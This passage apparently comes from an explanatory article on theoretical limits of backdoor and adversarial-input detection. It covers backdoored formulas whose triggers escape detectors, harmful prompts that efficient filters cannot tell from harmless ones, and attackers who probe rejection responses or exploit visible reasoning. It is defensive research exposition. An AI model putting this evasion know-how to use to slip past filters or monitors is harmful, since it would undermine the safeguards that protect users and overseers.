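The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and similar checks can fail for other kinds of model. Thomas Read found a backdoored logic formula in which every part receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger doesn't give any single part an unusual combination.

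This detector is also not designed for attackers who choose the input. If the clean tree makes a mistake at a shallow leaf, an attacker can submit an input that reaches that leaf, and the detector will accept it.

### Applying the theorems to deployed detectors

The encryption example rules out an efficient detector that works for every classification task, assuming secure encryption exists. It doesn't show that a particular spam filter or image detector will fail, since ordinary emails and photographs don't contain their correct labels in encrypted form. Ball and colleagues published a result closer to real products in 2025. According to Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, it shows that, for certain language models, there can be harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones.

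The batch guarantee is hard to use with neural networks. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, treated as a two-class task, the formula gives no guarantee once the VC dimension exceeds about 1,500. Networks with millions of parameters generally have a VC dimension far above that. Głuch and colleagues note that standard bounds of this kind are ineffective for such networks even without an attacker. A detector may still work well on these networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

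Głuch and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that about T² operations are enough to build a defence against an attacker limited to T operations, if the task has a defence. If an attack takes one second on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the defender's limit under this rule is about 10²⁸ operations, which would take the same processor about three million years. A particular task may need far fewer, as the example with numbers shows. But the general proof shows only that a good mixture of programs exists, and a defender would still have to find it.

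The October 2026 game also ends after the attacker sends one input or one batch. A deployed system may reveal whether it rejected each query. Because the coin is tossed only once, an attacker could use those responses to work out which of R's two checks is active. The theorem doesn't cover this attack, so a service that relied on such a rule would also have to limit queries or hide which ones it rejected.

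Doing more computing after receiving an input has helped less in practice than the theory of the active defence might suggest. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of image defences that work this way. Under adaptive attack, none of them was more robust than a fixed model, and all of them needed more computing for each answer. More recent work on language models that reason before answering found that longer reasoning improved robustness to many kinds of attack, but the benefit could reverse if the attacker could see the reasoning.
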